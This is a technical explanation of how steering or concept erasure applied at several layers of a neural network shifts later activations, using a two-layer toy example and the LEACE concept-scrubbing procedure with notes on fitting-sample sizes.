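Steering or erasing at more than one layer causes a distribution shift inside the model, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output. An edit at one layer therefore changes the distribution of activations that the next edit receives.

In a small example, the first layer has a single number, which takes the values 0 and 2 for the source class and is always 3 for the target class. The second layer turns x into (x, max(0, x − 3)). Without any edit, the second layer's averages are (1, 0) for the source class and (3, 0) for the target class, a gap of (2, 0).

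Now an engineer steers at the first layer by adding 2 to the source class, which gives 2 and 4. The second layer turns these values into (2, 0) and (4, 1), with an average of (3, 0.5). The source and target averages now match in the first coordinate but differ by 0.5 in the second, because the second layer is not linear. If the engineer also adds the second layer's old vector, (2, 0), the source average becomes (5, 0.5), which is about 2.06 from the target average and slightly further than before any steering. A vector fitted after the first edit would be (0, −0.5), and adding it would make the averages equal.

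*LEACE* introduces a procedure for erasing a concept throughout a network, called *concept scrubbing*. It fits and applies an eraser at the first layer, computes the second layer from the edited representations, fits the next eraser on the result, and continues to the last layer. On the fitting data, the class averages are then equal at every layer where an eraser acts.

On new data, errors left by erasers at early layers can persist. Each transformer layer adds its output to its input, so any gap between the means that remains after one edit carries over to the next layer. The first eraser leaves no gap on the sample used to fit it, so a second-layer eraser fitted on the same sample has nothing to correct in the part that carries over. On new inputs, the first eraser does leave a gap, and the second may not remove it.

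Reusing one fitting sample for all layers is usually better than fitting each layer on a fresh sample, provided that the engineer tests the complete edited model on other data. With 10,000 balanced inputs and 4,096 dimensions, an eraser fitted on all the inputs leaves an expected squared gap of about 1.6 in whitened coordinates if the signal is strong. Dividing the inputs among 32 layers leaves about 312 per layer and raises each eraser's expected squared gap to about 52.
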